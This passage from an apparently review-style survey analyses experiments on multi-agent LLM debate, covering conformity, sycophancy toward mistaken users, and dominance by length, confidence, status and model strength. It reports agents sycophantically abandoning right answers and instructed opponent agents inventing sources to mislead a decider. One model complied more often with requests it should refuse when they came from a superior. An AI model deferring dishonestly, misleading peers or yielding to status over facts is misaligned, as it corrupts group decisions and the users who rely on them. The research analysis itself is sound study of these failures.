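A fairer test of discussion compares it with a vote among the same agents before they talk. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) makes this comparison for ten groups of three agents running on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. GPT-4o-mini was the strongest model and Mistral the weakest. The agents debated for two rounds on CommonsenseQA, on MMLU (the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro) and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each figure is an average over five runs of 100 questions.

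| Majority vote before → after debate | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

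Debate lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA in all ten groups and on MMLU in seven, but raised it on GSM8K in six. Debate may work better for mathematics because an agent can check a calculation step by step, whereas on a common-sense question it often has to pick the answer that sounds best.

Wynn and colleagues stress that debate can do harm even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones. In support of this, groups of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent lost about 7 to 8 points of accuracy on all three question sets. Groups of two GPT-4o-mini agents and one weaker partner lost at most 2.2 points, and may not have lost anything, since each average has a standard error of about 1 to 3 points. Deference is also not the only possible cause of the large losses. Three copies of Mistral fell from 33.6% to 24.4% on MMLU, about what random guessing would give on four-option questions, which suggests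 confusion as much as deference.

Agents changed their answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of the other two shared it, and less likely the more of them agreed with it. This pattern is a sign of social influence, as Wynn and colleagues say, but an agent that sensibly treated its peers' answers as evidence would show it too.

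They then tried to make agreement less attractive. New instructions described a payoff of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and told the agents to maximise it. The number of flips from right to wrong did not fall significantly, and in many cases it rose. A single instruction is a crude remedy compared with systems such as CONSENSAGENT, which rewrites the agents' prompts to discourage copying, but the result is still some evidence about why agents switch. A payoff for being right should help if agents know the right answer and abandon it to avoid disagreement, but not if they switch because they believe their peers are right. It is also possible that the instruction simply has little effect on these models.

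### When the user is wrong

Agents can also defer to someone outside the discussion. *Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026) studies how agreement with a mistaken user spreads through a group of six models, two Llama and four Qwen2.5, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. A user names a wrong option on an MMLU question and asks whether it is correct. Each model answers "correct" or "incorrect", then reads the others' one-word answers and replies again, for five rounds in all. The researchers also asked the models each question without the user's opinion, to find cases where a model endorsed an answer it would not have given itself.

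Accuracy fell gradually over the rounds. Kasprova and colleagues also counted, for every change of answer, which peers had held the new answer in the previous round. If all five peers had equal influence, each would account for 20% of a model's changes. Llama-3B, one of the two smallest models and far from the most capable, appeared to have the most influence. It accounted for 23–27% of the changes in each of the other models, compared with 17–23% for the Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

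These percentages do not prove that Llama-3B in particular influenced the other agents. There were only two possible answers, so an agent that changed its answer had to switch to the other one, and every peer that already held that answer was credited with influencing the change. A model that often sides with the user will therefore often be credited when another model switches to the user's answer, whatever the reason for the switch. The agents also did not see their own previous answers, so some of the changes may be fresh attempts at the question. Because the agents gave no reasons, the experiment shows how answers spread without arguments, but not whether arguments would have stopped the error.

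In a second condition, each agent also received labels that ranked its peers from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic", based on how often they had agreed with a user who was wrong in earlier tests. The accuracy of the final majority rose by 10.5 points, and by about 14 points on 15 further subjects. Sycophancy towards peers also fell by one measure, as the smaller models changed their answers less often.

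The gain probably overstates how useful the labels are. The user was wrong on every question, so a group that always answered "incorrect" would have scored 100%. The text explaining the labels mentioned users' incorrect stances, which is a hint to distrust the user. Random labels also generally reduced agreement with the user, though less than the real ones did. A test in which the user is sometimes right would show whether the agents had learned whom to trust or had only become more likely to disagree with the user.

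### Asking again without peers

None of these experiments shows how often peers caused an agent to change its answer. An agent can change its answer just by reconsidering it, and debate instructions often invite a change by asking for an "updated answer". *Not All Flips Are Conformity* addresses this by having each agent reconsider three separate times from the same starting point. The agent first reconsiders alone, then with its peers' answers, and then with both their answers and their reasons.

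Each group had five GPT-4o agents. The agents disagreed in the first round on 1,040 of 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. These questions went on to a second round, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. The first two columns below cover these pairs, and the last covers all 4,900 questions.

| What the agent saw before its second answer | Changed its answer | Individual answers right | Majority vote right |
|---|---|---|---|
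| First answers, for comparison | – | 36.9% | 76.2% |
| Nothing from its peers | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.4% |
| Peers' answers | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.2% |
| Peers' answers and reasons | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.4% |

Most of the answer changes in such a debate also occur when the agent reflects alone. Seeing peers' answers raised the rate of change by only 10 percentage points, but this is a net figure, since peers' answers can also keep an agent from changing its own. While 1,094 agents changed their answer only after seeing their peers' answers, 581 changed only when reflecting alone.

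The study therefore defines strict conformity more narrowly. An agent must keep its answer when it reflects alone but switch to a peer's answer when it sees its peers' answers. Of the 3,277 cases that were stable under reflection, 960 (29.3%) met this test. Even this figure may be too high, because one reflection is weak evidence of stability. On another set of questions, repeated identical first calls to GPT-4o gave different answers in 22.4% of comparisons. Some agents that kept their answer on the first reflection would have changed it on a second, even without peers. Running the reflection condition again and scoring it as if it were peer exposure would show how much to subtract from the 29.3%.

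Strict conformity helped slightly more often than it hurt, turning 349 wrong answers into right ones and 295 right answers into wrong ones. The other 316 switches went from one wrong answer to another. Agents also had few chances to correct a mistake. Among stable agents with a wrong answer, 49% had no peer with the right one, and only 11% faced a majority that had it. In cases with equal support for the agent's own answer, agents took a right answer from their peers about 9 percentage points more often than they gave one up. By contrast, the small models that Qu and colleagues tested with scripted peers seemed easier to mislead than to correct. This difference suggests that the effect of conformity depends partly on the mix of answers that peers give.

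A separate test varied that mix by showing agents that had started with a wrong answer the answers of four peers. The agents then gave the right answer 5.6% of the time when no peer was right, 14.0% when one was right and the other three agreed on a wrong answer, 61.2% when two were right, and 89.2% when three were right.

Reasons made life harder for lone agents. Among those who were right while none of their four peers agreed with them, 68% gave up the right answer when they saw only the peers' answers, and 96% did so when they also saw the reasons. There were only 98 such cases, but they are the ones in which a group most needs its dissenter. To find out what it is about reasons that has this effect, the researchers had a single peer defend a wrong answer in four ways:

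| What came with the peer's wrong answer | GPT-4o adopted it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text that did not solve the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Generic text that merely resembled reasoning raised adoption by 13 points in GPT-4o, lowered it by 12 points in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and hardly changed it in Qwen3-Plus. The text had no bearing on the question, so GPT-4o's increase was deference. A specific wrong argument raised adoption in all three models, so bad reasons could also persuade them. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary debates because the researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. In another run with different materials, the generic text raised GPT-4o's rate by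 only 2 points over the bare answer.

Moving from private reflection to full debate turned 107 majority votes from wrong to right and another 107 from right to wrong, so the groups were no more accurate overall. The debate used 57% more tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Telling the agents most likely to switch answers to think independently reduced both helpful and harmful switches and had no detectable effect on accuracy.

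How often agents change their answers without seeing their peers' answers depends heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when reflecting alone. Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1% alone but only 47.8% when shown its peers' answers, so comparing the two rates directly would give peers a negative effect for this model. Among agents that would otherwise have kept their answers, the share that switched to a peer's answer comes to about 22% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 39% for Qwen3-Plus. With GPT-4o, asking the model to "reconsider" the question instead of answering it "again" nearly doubled the rate of changed answers, from 8.8% to 16.7%.

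### Reasons from the wrong problem

Peers' messages also make the prompt longer, and length alone can disturb a model. To control for this, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran teams of ten identical agents for three rounds under three conditions. In the debate, each agent read the answers and shortened reasoning of its nine peers. In isolated self-correction, it saw only its own previous answer. In the third condition, which was the control for length, it read peers' reasoning about unrelated problems. In all three conditions, the team's answer was the one that most agents gave.

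The models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the questions were hard for them. GSM-Hard replaces the numbers in school mathematics problems with large, unusual ones, and MMLU-Hard covers difficult subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

| Accuracy | One agent, one attempt | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
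| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

In mathematics, ten Qwen agents working alone and then voting did slightly better than debate (last column), so the more than doubling of accuracy between the first two columns doesn't show that debate itself helped. Self-correction beat debate in all six rows and used less than half the tokens, although the differences for Llama are small enough to be chance.

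In mathematics, Ministral's agents abandoned 70% of their right answers from one round to the next, but they don't seem to have been copying a majority. Copying should have raised the average share of agents behind the team's most common answer, but that share was only 42% in the debate, against 55% under self-correction. The third condition suggests that more than half of the lost accuracy came with any long text from peers, relevant or not. Unrelated reasoning alone lowered accuracy by 17 points compared with self-correction, and relevant reasoning lowered it by a further 10.6. This split is approximate, because the unrelated texts were sensible solutions to other problems and might have helped a little.

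The results for Qwen and Llama are more consistent with conformity. Qwen's average agreement on MMLU-Hard reached 90% in the debate, compared with about 81% in the other two conditions, while its accuracy was lower. Contact with two peers produced most of the effect of contact with nine. Bertalanič and Fortuna also report that Qwen's agents adopted the previous round's most common answer 85.5% of the time. This figure probably includes agents that already held that answer, so it overstates deference. It cannot be the share of agents that switched, because the same agents kept 87% of their right answers.

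They also point out right answers that the team had but did not use. On MMLU-Hard, at least one of the ten Llama agents gave the right answer to 69% of the questions, but the team got only 45% right. Some of this gap comes from right answers that the team could have used. But if ten agents guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰), and no method of discussion could reliably identify the right guess.

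### Convergence by persuasion

The studies so far attribute at least part of the agreement to deference. In *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (EPJ Data Science, 2025), Cau and Pansanella also find that agents converge, but they attribute this to what they call an asymmetric persuasion process. Their agents accept some opinions much more readily than others, whereas a merely sycophantic agent would accept whatever its partner said.

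An earlier version, *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, 2025), simulated 140 agents running on Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B. The agents discussed the old philosophical puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts are replaced. Each agent received a starting opinion on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement with a statement. At each step, one agent argued for its opinion to another, which could accept, reject or ignore it and move its own opinion by one point.

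Populations that started evenly spread or split between the extremes ended up agreeing with the statement. Mistral agents accepted agreeing opinions far more often than disagreeing ones. They ended up agreeing even when every agent had started on the disagreeing side, with about 70% disagreeing strongly. Conformity to a majority cannot explain this last result, which is the best evidence for the paper's view.

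Other results fit this explanation less well. Llama agents in the evenly spread population accepted almost any opinion at high rates, which is close to indiscriminate agreement, and the earlier version named sycophancy as one of the agents' two main characteristics. More importantly, the evenly spread and split populations agreed both with the statement that the ship was the same and with the statement that it was not. Arguments about the ship could hardly have persuaded them of both. And when every Mistral agent started out disagreeing, there was initially no agent to argue for agreement. The likelier cause is a tendency to agree with whatever statement is in the prompt. This tendency is close to sycophancy in its original sense, with the statement in the user's place, and is distinct from deference to peers.

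Other simulations suggest that models also have preferred positions. In *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, pairs of agents typically moved towards a particular position on each topic, mostly in the first round, and those that started further away moved further. Some agents failed to hold their assigned opinion even before the discussion began. An agent that returns to its model's usual position can look as if its partner persuaded it.

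Agreement on open questions is also hard to measure. In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) had two Llama-3.2-3B agents debate 362 contested topics for three rounds. The agents were not told to agree, but their final positions had an average similarity of 0.88. However, this score measures how close two texts are in meaning, and opposed statements on the same topic can also score high. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) describes the evidence from simulations of this kind as largely qualitative.

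Cau and Pansanella's finding is compatible with the others because it concerns a different question. Their agents gave up opinions that the researchers had assigned to them, on a puzzle without a right answer, so nobody could count how often they abandoned a right one. The debates on exam questions rarely varied how the question was worded. An experiment could combine the two approaches by giving agents both a statement and its opposite on questions with known answers, and having each agent respond alone, after seeing a peer's bare opinion, and after seeing a peer's argument. A change of answer would count as persuasion only if it depended on the quality of the argument.

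## Experiments on dominance: length, confidence, status and model strength

An agent can come to lead a group because it has the best reasons, but it might also do so by writing a long message, having an expert title or refusing to change its position. In most experiments on dominance, researchers instruct one agent to argue for a wrong answer, hold its ground or play a boss, and then measure how far another agent follows. These experiments show how much influence a faulty or hijacked agent could have, but not how often an agent takes the lead in an ordinary discussion. There is much less evidence on dominance that arises without instructions, and the most direct evidence comes from a game with no right answers.

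### One decider and five peers

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, studied an arrangement in which one agent consults others and then answers for all of them. This decider read a question and messages from five peers in random order. Each message gave an answer and, by default, a one-sentence reason. The researchers instructed some peers, the opponents, to argue for a particular wrong option and to sound convincing, inventing sources if necessary. The others tried to answer correctly.

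The table gives the decider's accuracy on questions about gender from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. In this set, the text of each question contains the answer. The decider and its peers all ran on the same model.

| Opponents among the five peers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.3% | 77.2% | 73.7% | 65.2% | 56.6% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.4% | 81.4% | 65.1% | 40.2% | 27.3% | 19.7% |
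| Gemma3-12B | 95.0% | 93.6% | 90.7% | 66.4% | 31.6% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.5% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 78.6% | 61.8% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4o | 93.5% | 93.0% | 91.0% | 65.9% | 49.7% | 38.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 87.3% | 86.3% | 84.0% | 70.1% | 54.1% | 41.6% |

Most models stayed accurate against one or two opponents, but their accuracy fell sharply against three. Each opponent replaced an ordinary peer, so the majority usually changed sides when there were three. The decider was prompted to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents", which encourages counting answers. A decider that only counted answers would have lost almost all its accuracy against three opponents, but the models still got 40–79% right, so they used something besides the count.

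In a separate run, Ko and colleagues asked deciders to explain their decisions. One question described a fight that began outside a bar when a man threw a bottle at a bartender who had refused to serve him. Three of the five peers argued that nobody could tell who started the fight. The decider agreed and gave the majority's view as its reason.

Accuracy sometimes fell later or more gradually. Other BBQ questions don't give enough information to answer, so the right answer is "unknown". On those about gender, Qwen2.5-14B still scored 93.7% against three opponents, but 56.5% against four and 7.4% against five. On social science questions from MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o fell from 75.0% with no opponents to 66.0% with three and 41.5% with five.

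Ko and colleagues also tested o4-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, as the decider among GPT-4o peers. They conclude that reasoning did not protect it. That is true of the open questions, but reasoning seems to have helped on the clear ones, where the text gave the answer. With five opponents on questions about race, o4-mini got 71.7% of the clear questions right, compared with 51.6% for GPT-4o as decider. On the open questions, o4-mini got 27.8% right and GPT-4o got 23.7%.

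Following a majority is conformity, and the instructions here ensured that a majority of opponents was always wrong. The tests that come closer to measuring dominance keep the number of opponents fixed and vary the kind of opponent.

### Stronger opponents

Ko and colleagues ran the opponents on different models while two sizes of Qwen2.5 served as the decider. The table shows the decider's accuracy against three opponents.

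| Opponents run on | BBQ: 7B decider | BBQ: 14B decider | MMLU-Pro: 7B decider | MMLU-Pro: 14B decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.0% | 78.9% | 29.9% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 69.4% | 22.6% | 31.3% |
| Gemma3-12B | 67.9% | 69.9% | 22.2% | 32.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.9% | 74.1% | 25.4% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 72.4% | 25.2% | 35.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 73.4% | 72.2% | 25.8% | 31.5% |

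Within the Qwen family, larger opponents lowered the decider's accuracy by 5 to 10 points more than smaller ones did when the decider faced several opponents. With a single opponent, the difference on these two benchmarks was at most 1.6 points. It was larger in one other task, choosing the right software tool for a request, where the 7B decider was 6 points less accurate against a single 14B opponent than against a single 7B one.

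GPT-4o, probably the strongest model in the list, was often not the most effective opponent. Ko and colleagues suggest that a decider is persuaded more by arguments from models in its own family. Their tests with Gemma deciders are consistent with this, since Gemma3-12B opponents harmed a Gemma3-12B decider more than GPT-4o opponents did. But Gemma3-12B also misled the Qwen deciders about as well as Qwen2.5-14B did, although it comes from another developer. Alternatively, OpenAI's models may argue less well for answers they would not give themselves.

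In an ordinary group, it should mostly help that stronger models have more influence, because they are more often right. Every opponent in the experiment was wrong by design, so the results show the harm when a strong model is mistaken or someone has hijacked it, but can't show this benefit.

### Long arguments and persuasive style

People who talk more tend to gain influence in groups. To test whether this holds for agents, Ko and colleagues gave the decider one opponent and four ordinary peers, and lengthened the opponent's argument in steps from one sentence to three paragraphs. For the 14B model on the clear gender questions, the argument grew from about 53 words to about 254.

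| Decider's accuracy on BBQ | 7B, one sentence | 7B, three paragraphs | 14B, one sentence | 14B, three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, open | 97.9% | 94.0% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Gender, clear | 77.2% | 74.0% | 81.4% | 71.9% |
| Race, open | 94.0% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| Race, clear | 85.8% | 82.7% | 91.4% | 81.2% |

On BBQ, the larger model lost about 10 points on the clear questions, three times as much as the smaller one, and almost nothing on the open ones. Outside BBQ, neither model lost as much as 3 points on any set of questions. The smallest of those sets had 200 questions, so a one-point drop there is a difference of two answers.

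Ko and colleagues conclude that length alone can override the facts. But three paragraphs can hold more arguments than one sentence, so their experiment doesn't separate length from content. Padding the one sentence with repetition instead of new arguments would separate them. Padding alone may have some effect, since generic text sometimes swayed GPT-4o in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*.

The clear questions may also be less clear than their name suggests. In one, a neighbour comforts a man who has recently received a mental health diagnosis, and the question is who does not have such a diagnosis. The benchmark's answer is the neighbour. A 7B decider that had read a single 14B opponent chose "unknown" on the reasonable grounds that the text gives no information about the neighbour's health. When the wrong option is "unknown", an opponent that argues carefully can make a reasonable case for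 it, and a larger model may be better able to follow that case. This would explain why the larger model lost accuracy only on the clear questions, though Ko and colleagues do not test it.

In the test of style, extra instructions told three opponents to present themselves as experienced experts, to argue from logic and evidence, or to appeal to emotion. No style made the opponents more effective against the 7B decider, and in a few cases its accuracy rose slightly. The 14B decider did worse on all parts of MMLU-Pro when opponents claimed expertise or argued from logic. All three styles lowered its accuracy on the open BBQ questions, by up to 7 points, but none lowered it on the clear ones.

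Ko and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which more capable models are more sensitive to social persuasion, but two sizes of one model are weak evidence for a general rule. The comparison may also understate the effect of style, because the baseline instructions already asked opponents to be persuasive, and several asked them to sound authoritative. An instruction can make an agent write a long message or sound like an expert whether or not its answer is right.

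### Confidence and expertise

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that discussions of questions with checkable answers can converge on the member who is right or on the one who sounds most confident. Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, report that agents are most likely to follow a peer when they are unsure themselves and perceive the peer as confident. The peer's wording never changed, so this result does not show an effect of tone.

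They measure perceived confidence as the probability that the agent itself gives to the peer's answer. On a multiple-choice question, a model assigns a probability to every option, such as 50% to A, 30% to C, 15% to B and 5% to D, and here it would answer A. The researchers then told the model that one peer had chosen another option. On six benchmarks, GPT-4o mini changed its answer 48% of the time when the peer named its second choice, 33% when the peer's option was drawn at random from the model's own probabilities, and 29% when the peer named its last choice. Four other OpenAI models also changed their answers more often when the peer named their second choice than when it named their last.

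So agents follow a peer most readily to an answer they already found plausible. That is reasonable, and it resembles Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's finding that the newest models shift towards words they sometimes offer unprompted. It isn't evidence that a confident tone persuades them. On MMLU-Pro, the model changed 51% of its answers when the peer named the model's second choice, and accuracy fell from 45% to 41%. Many of the switches must have corrected a mistake or replaced one wrong answer with another, since accuracy fell so little.

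The same experiment tested labels. The peer always named the agent's second choice, and one added sentence described the peer:

| Description of the peer | Agent changed its answer |
|---|---|
| Graduate degree | 51% |
| College degree | 48% |
| High school diploma | 46% |
| Employer | 54% |
| Employee | 52% |
| Expert in the question's field | 55% |
| Expert in another field | 48% |

Education and rank had small effects. Expertise mattered more, especially on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions. There the agent changed its answer 72% of the time when the label described an expert in the question's field and 46% of the time when it described an expert in another field. Accuracy was 40% with either label, as expected, because the researchers attached the labels at random to the same answers, so a label carried no information about who was right. An accurate description of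 members' expertise would be worth following in a real group, but the results show that an agent gives weight to a description it cannot check.

Cho and colleagues also let five agents revise their answers after seeing one another's. One condition combined the three things that had increased switching: peers with graduate degrees, reasons for each answer, and disagreeing peers listed first. The agents changed 63% of their answers on MMLU-Pro, compared with 55% in the baseline. The groups ended unanimous about equally often (54% and 56% of questions), but they were unanimous and correct on 29% of questions, compared with 18% in the baseline. The most likely cause of this improvement is the reasons, which the baseline supplied only some of the time, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the other two changes.

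### Status

*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) describes whole conversations between two agents with unequal roles, such as a school principal and a teacher or a head chef and a sous chef. The experiments above only placed a one-line title before an answer. In these conversations, one agent tried to change the other's mind on a topic such as health or finance. The opening arguments came from an existing collection of persuasive dialogues. GPT-5 then judged whether the attempt had succeeded.

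| Attempts that succeeded | Low-status persuader | High-status persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% |
| Phi-3-Med | 18.3% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% |

High-status speakers did better in all six models, by 1.6 to 6.4 points, but most attempts failed regardless of the speaker's status. The gap was mostly smaller in larger models. Within model families, it fell from 6.1 points in the small Llama to 1.6 in the large one, from 4.7 to 1.8 in Qwen, and from 4.1 to 3.3 in Mistral. It also narrowed a little during the conversation in the small models, for example from 5.9 points after five turns to 5.1 after fifteen in Qwen 2.5 7B, but stayed near 3 in GPT-5.

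Qwen 2.5 7B also complied more often with requests it should refuse when they came from a superior (11.5%) than when they came from a subordinate (8.1%).

These differences are small, and human raters agreed with the judge about 80% of the time. Random errors by the judge would only make the gap harder to detect, but if GPT-5 itself tends to find a principal's arguments more convincing, that bias accounts for some of the gap. The agents were also playing roles, and a model may portray a teacher giving way to a principal because it is plausible behavior for the character, even if the model has no general tendency to defer to rank. Cho and colleagues found no such tendency on questions of opinion, where their agent changed its answer slightly more often for an employee than for an employer.

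The study measured persuasion, not accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the higher-status speaker was more often right. A job title could reflect knowledge in a real organisation, but an agent's title is assigned by a developer in the prompt. Calling one copy of a model the principal doesn't give it more knowledge than another copy.

Vijjini and colleagues also instructed the models to show no authority bias. With GPT-5, the success rate dropped to 1.6% for low-status persuaders and 1.8% for high-status ones. The instruction removed the status gap by making the agents almost impossible to persuade.

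### Refusing to move

An agent can lead a discussion simply by keeping its position while the others look for agreement. In *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023) gave each GPT-3.5 agent a random number between 0 and 100 and asked the agents to settle on one number. Without further instructions, the agents usually moved to the average. When the researchers told one of two agents to be stubborn and the other to be suggestible, the suggestible agent gradually moved to the stubborn one's number.

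Suppose that one of n agents never changes its number and that each of the others adopts the average of all n numbers in every round. Once the others agree with one another, each further round multiplies their distance from the stubborn agent's number by (n − 1)/n. With three agents, the distance falls by a third per round. With ten, it falls by only a tenth, but the other nine still cover about 65% of the distance in ten rounds. A group of any size eventually converges on the stubborn agent's number. Two stubborn agents with different numbers split the group or deadlock it.

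Some of this behaviour also appeared without instructions. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that kept its number and waited for the others to move to it, which they did. In another run, an agent moved to 81 because it wrongly believed that all the others were about to, and they gradually followed. The numbers were arbitrary, so neither agent led by being right. These are single examples from a model that is now very old, but they show that an agent needs neither knowledge nor an instruction to lead.

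### Which model leads when nobody is told to

*Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines unprompted dominance more systematically, and with much newer models. In it, 24 agents play a naming game. Eight run on a large model, eight on a medium one and eight on a small one, all from the same family, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Each agent's memory holds the last 20 labels it heard and starts out filled with one meaningless five-letter string, which differs by model. In each step, a random agent says a label, and another random agent adds it to its memory and drops the oldest entry. The prompt doesn't mention a reward or a goal of agreement, but the population still settles on one label, which shows which model led.

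In all seven families, the strongest model's label won most often, followed by the medium model's and then the small one's. In populations of two models, where chance is 50%, the larger one won 83% of the time in Qwen 3.5, 81% in Claude 5, and 67% in both GPT-5 and Gemma 4. When three models of similar size from different families played together, they won 39%, 36% and 25% of the games, close to the one third expected by chance.

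To explain this, Minegishi and colleagues give each model an assertion strength, w, which measures how far an agent exaggerates the majority in its own memory. If an agent's memory holds 12 entries of one label and 8 of another, an agent with a strength of zero says the first label 60% of the time, which matches that label's share of its memory. The higher the strength, the closer it comes to saying the first label every time. An agent with high assertion strength therefore keeps repeating its old label as other labels gradually enter its memory. It behaves like a mild version of the stubborn agent, but it does change its label once another label has a clear majority in its memory.

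If x_k is the share of label k in what the population says and w_k is the assertion strength of the model that started with it, the share changes at the rate

dx_k/dτ = x_k (w_k x_k − Σ w_l x_l²),

where the sum runs over all labels and one unit of τ is the time it takes to renew an agent's memory. A label spreads when its share multiplied by its strength is above the population's average. At the start all three shares are one third, and the rate reduces to (w_k − w̄)/9, where w̄ is the mean of the three strengths. For Gemma 4 the estimated strengths were 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52 from the largest model to the smallest. The largest model's label therefore starts to grow at a rate of 0.043, the medium one's grows at 0.016, and the smallest one's shrinks at 0.059. The lead then feeds itself, because a label that agents say more often also spreads faster. In the real games the largest model's label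 won 78% of the time.

The equation's predictions for each stretch of 24 steps had a correlation of 0.65 with the measured changes. But Minegishi and colleagues estimated the strengths from the same games they are meant to explain, so the match between strength and winning is partly circular. Measuring each model's strength outside the game would be a better test, which they name as an open question. They conjecture that large models have high assertion strength because these models are better at picking up a pattern from the examples in a prompt.

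A game of meaningless labels is very different from a debate, because the agents give no reasons and can't be wrong. In the discussions that Kasprova and colleagues studied, one of the smallest models appeared to have the most influence, though that may have been an effect of how they counted. Still, the game shows that a stronger model can lead a group even when it has no better knowledge to offer, an effect that debates on exam questions cannot isolate. A stronger model's lead over weaker models in a real discussion therefore doesn't by itself show that they recognised a better answer.

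### When the agent with the right answer leads

In other unscripted groups, agents that were right did have more influence. In *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026), groups of 32 agents answered competition mathematics problems with two options each. All agents in a group ran on the same model, one of four small ones that included GPT-4o mini and Qwen3.5-9B. Each agent had seen the worked solution to a different problem, so their expertise differed somewhat. Agents could exchange messages only with certain neighbours, some of which the prompt described as friendly and some as unfriendly. Each message gave the sender's answer and one reason. After eight rounds, more majorities had gone from wrong to right than from right to wrong in all four models. In the weights that the researchers fitted to the runs, friendly neighbours with the right answer had more influence than those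 with a wrong one.

This is the best evidence here that correct answers can have more influence without agents being told to favour them. The reason is less clear. The fitted model does not account for the content of the messages, so it cannot show whether the correct answer came with better reasons. An agent that had nearly solved the problem would also move more easily to the correct answer than to the wrong one, and the fit could count this as extra influence from its neighbours. A condition in which agents tried again without messages would have separated the agents' own progress from their neighbours' influence. Mathematics also makes this result more likely, since an agent can check a step for itself. On political statements, where there was nothing to check, the groups in three of the four models drifted to the political right.

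*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) concluded that weaker models are poor at judging the quality of what others write. The study examined debates on logical reasoning, used the model DeepSeek-R1 to rate each agent's reasoning from 1 to 4, and checked whether agents followed the highly rated opinions. Groups seldom overturned a wrong consensus, but when they did, the change contributed more to final accuracy than any other kind.

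The hardest test would be a group in which a weaker model is right and a stronger one is wrong. El and colleagues' findings about correct neighbours come from groups that each ran on one model, and the naming game had no right answers. Ko and colleagues come closest. With one 14B opponent against four ordinary 7B peers, the 7B decider's accuracy on BBQ was 87.2%, almost the same as with a 7B opponent, so a single stronger agent seldom prevailed over four weaker ones who were mostly right. This result does not establish how a lone weaker agent with the right answer would fare against several stronger ones, and groups of agents often fail to follow a member who is the expert.

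## Teams whose members hold different facts or skills

In most of the debates described so far, all the agents had the same question and information, so any of them could in principle have found the answer alone. A team is more useful when its members know different things. One agent may have read a company's server logs while another has read its customers' complaints, or one model may be good at chemistry while its partners are not. The right decision may then require one member's view to prevail over all the others'. Equal influence can make such a team fail, so low influence asymmetry is not always a good sign.

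### The hidden profile task

Social psychologists have studied this problem since 1985 using Stasser and Titus's hidden profile task. In this task, the facts that every member knows favour a wrong choice, but the facts that only one member knows favour the right one. Suppose four agents must hire one of two candidates, Archer or Bell, and each fact is an equally important strength of one candidate.

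| | Strengths of Archer | Strengths of Bell |
|---|---|---|
| All four agents know | 3 | 1 |
| Each agent alone knows | 0 | 1 |
| Each agent's total before discussion | 3 | 2 |
| The group's total | 3 | 5 |

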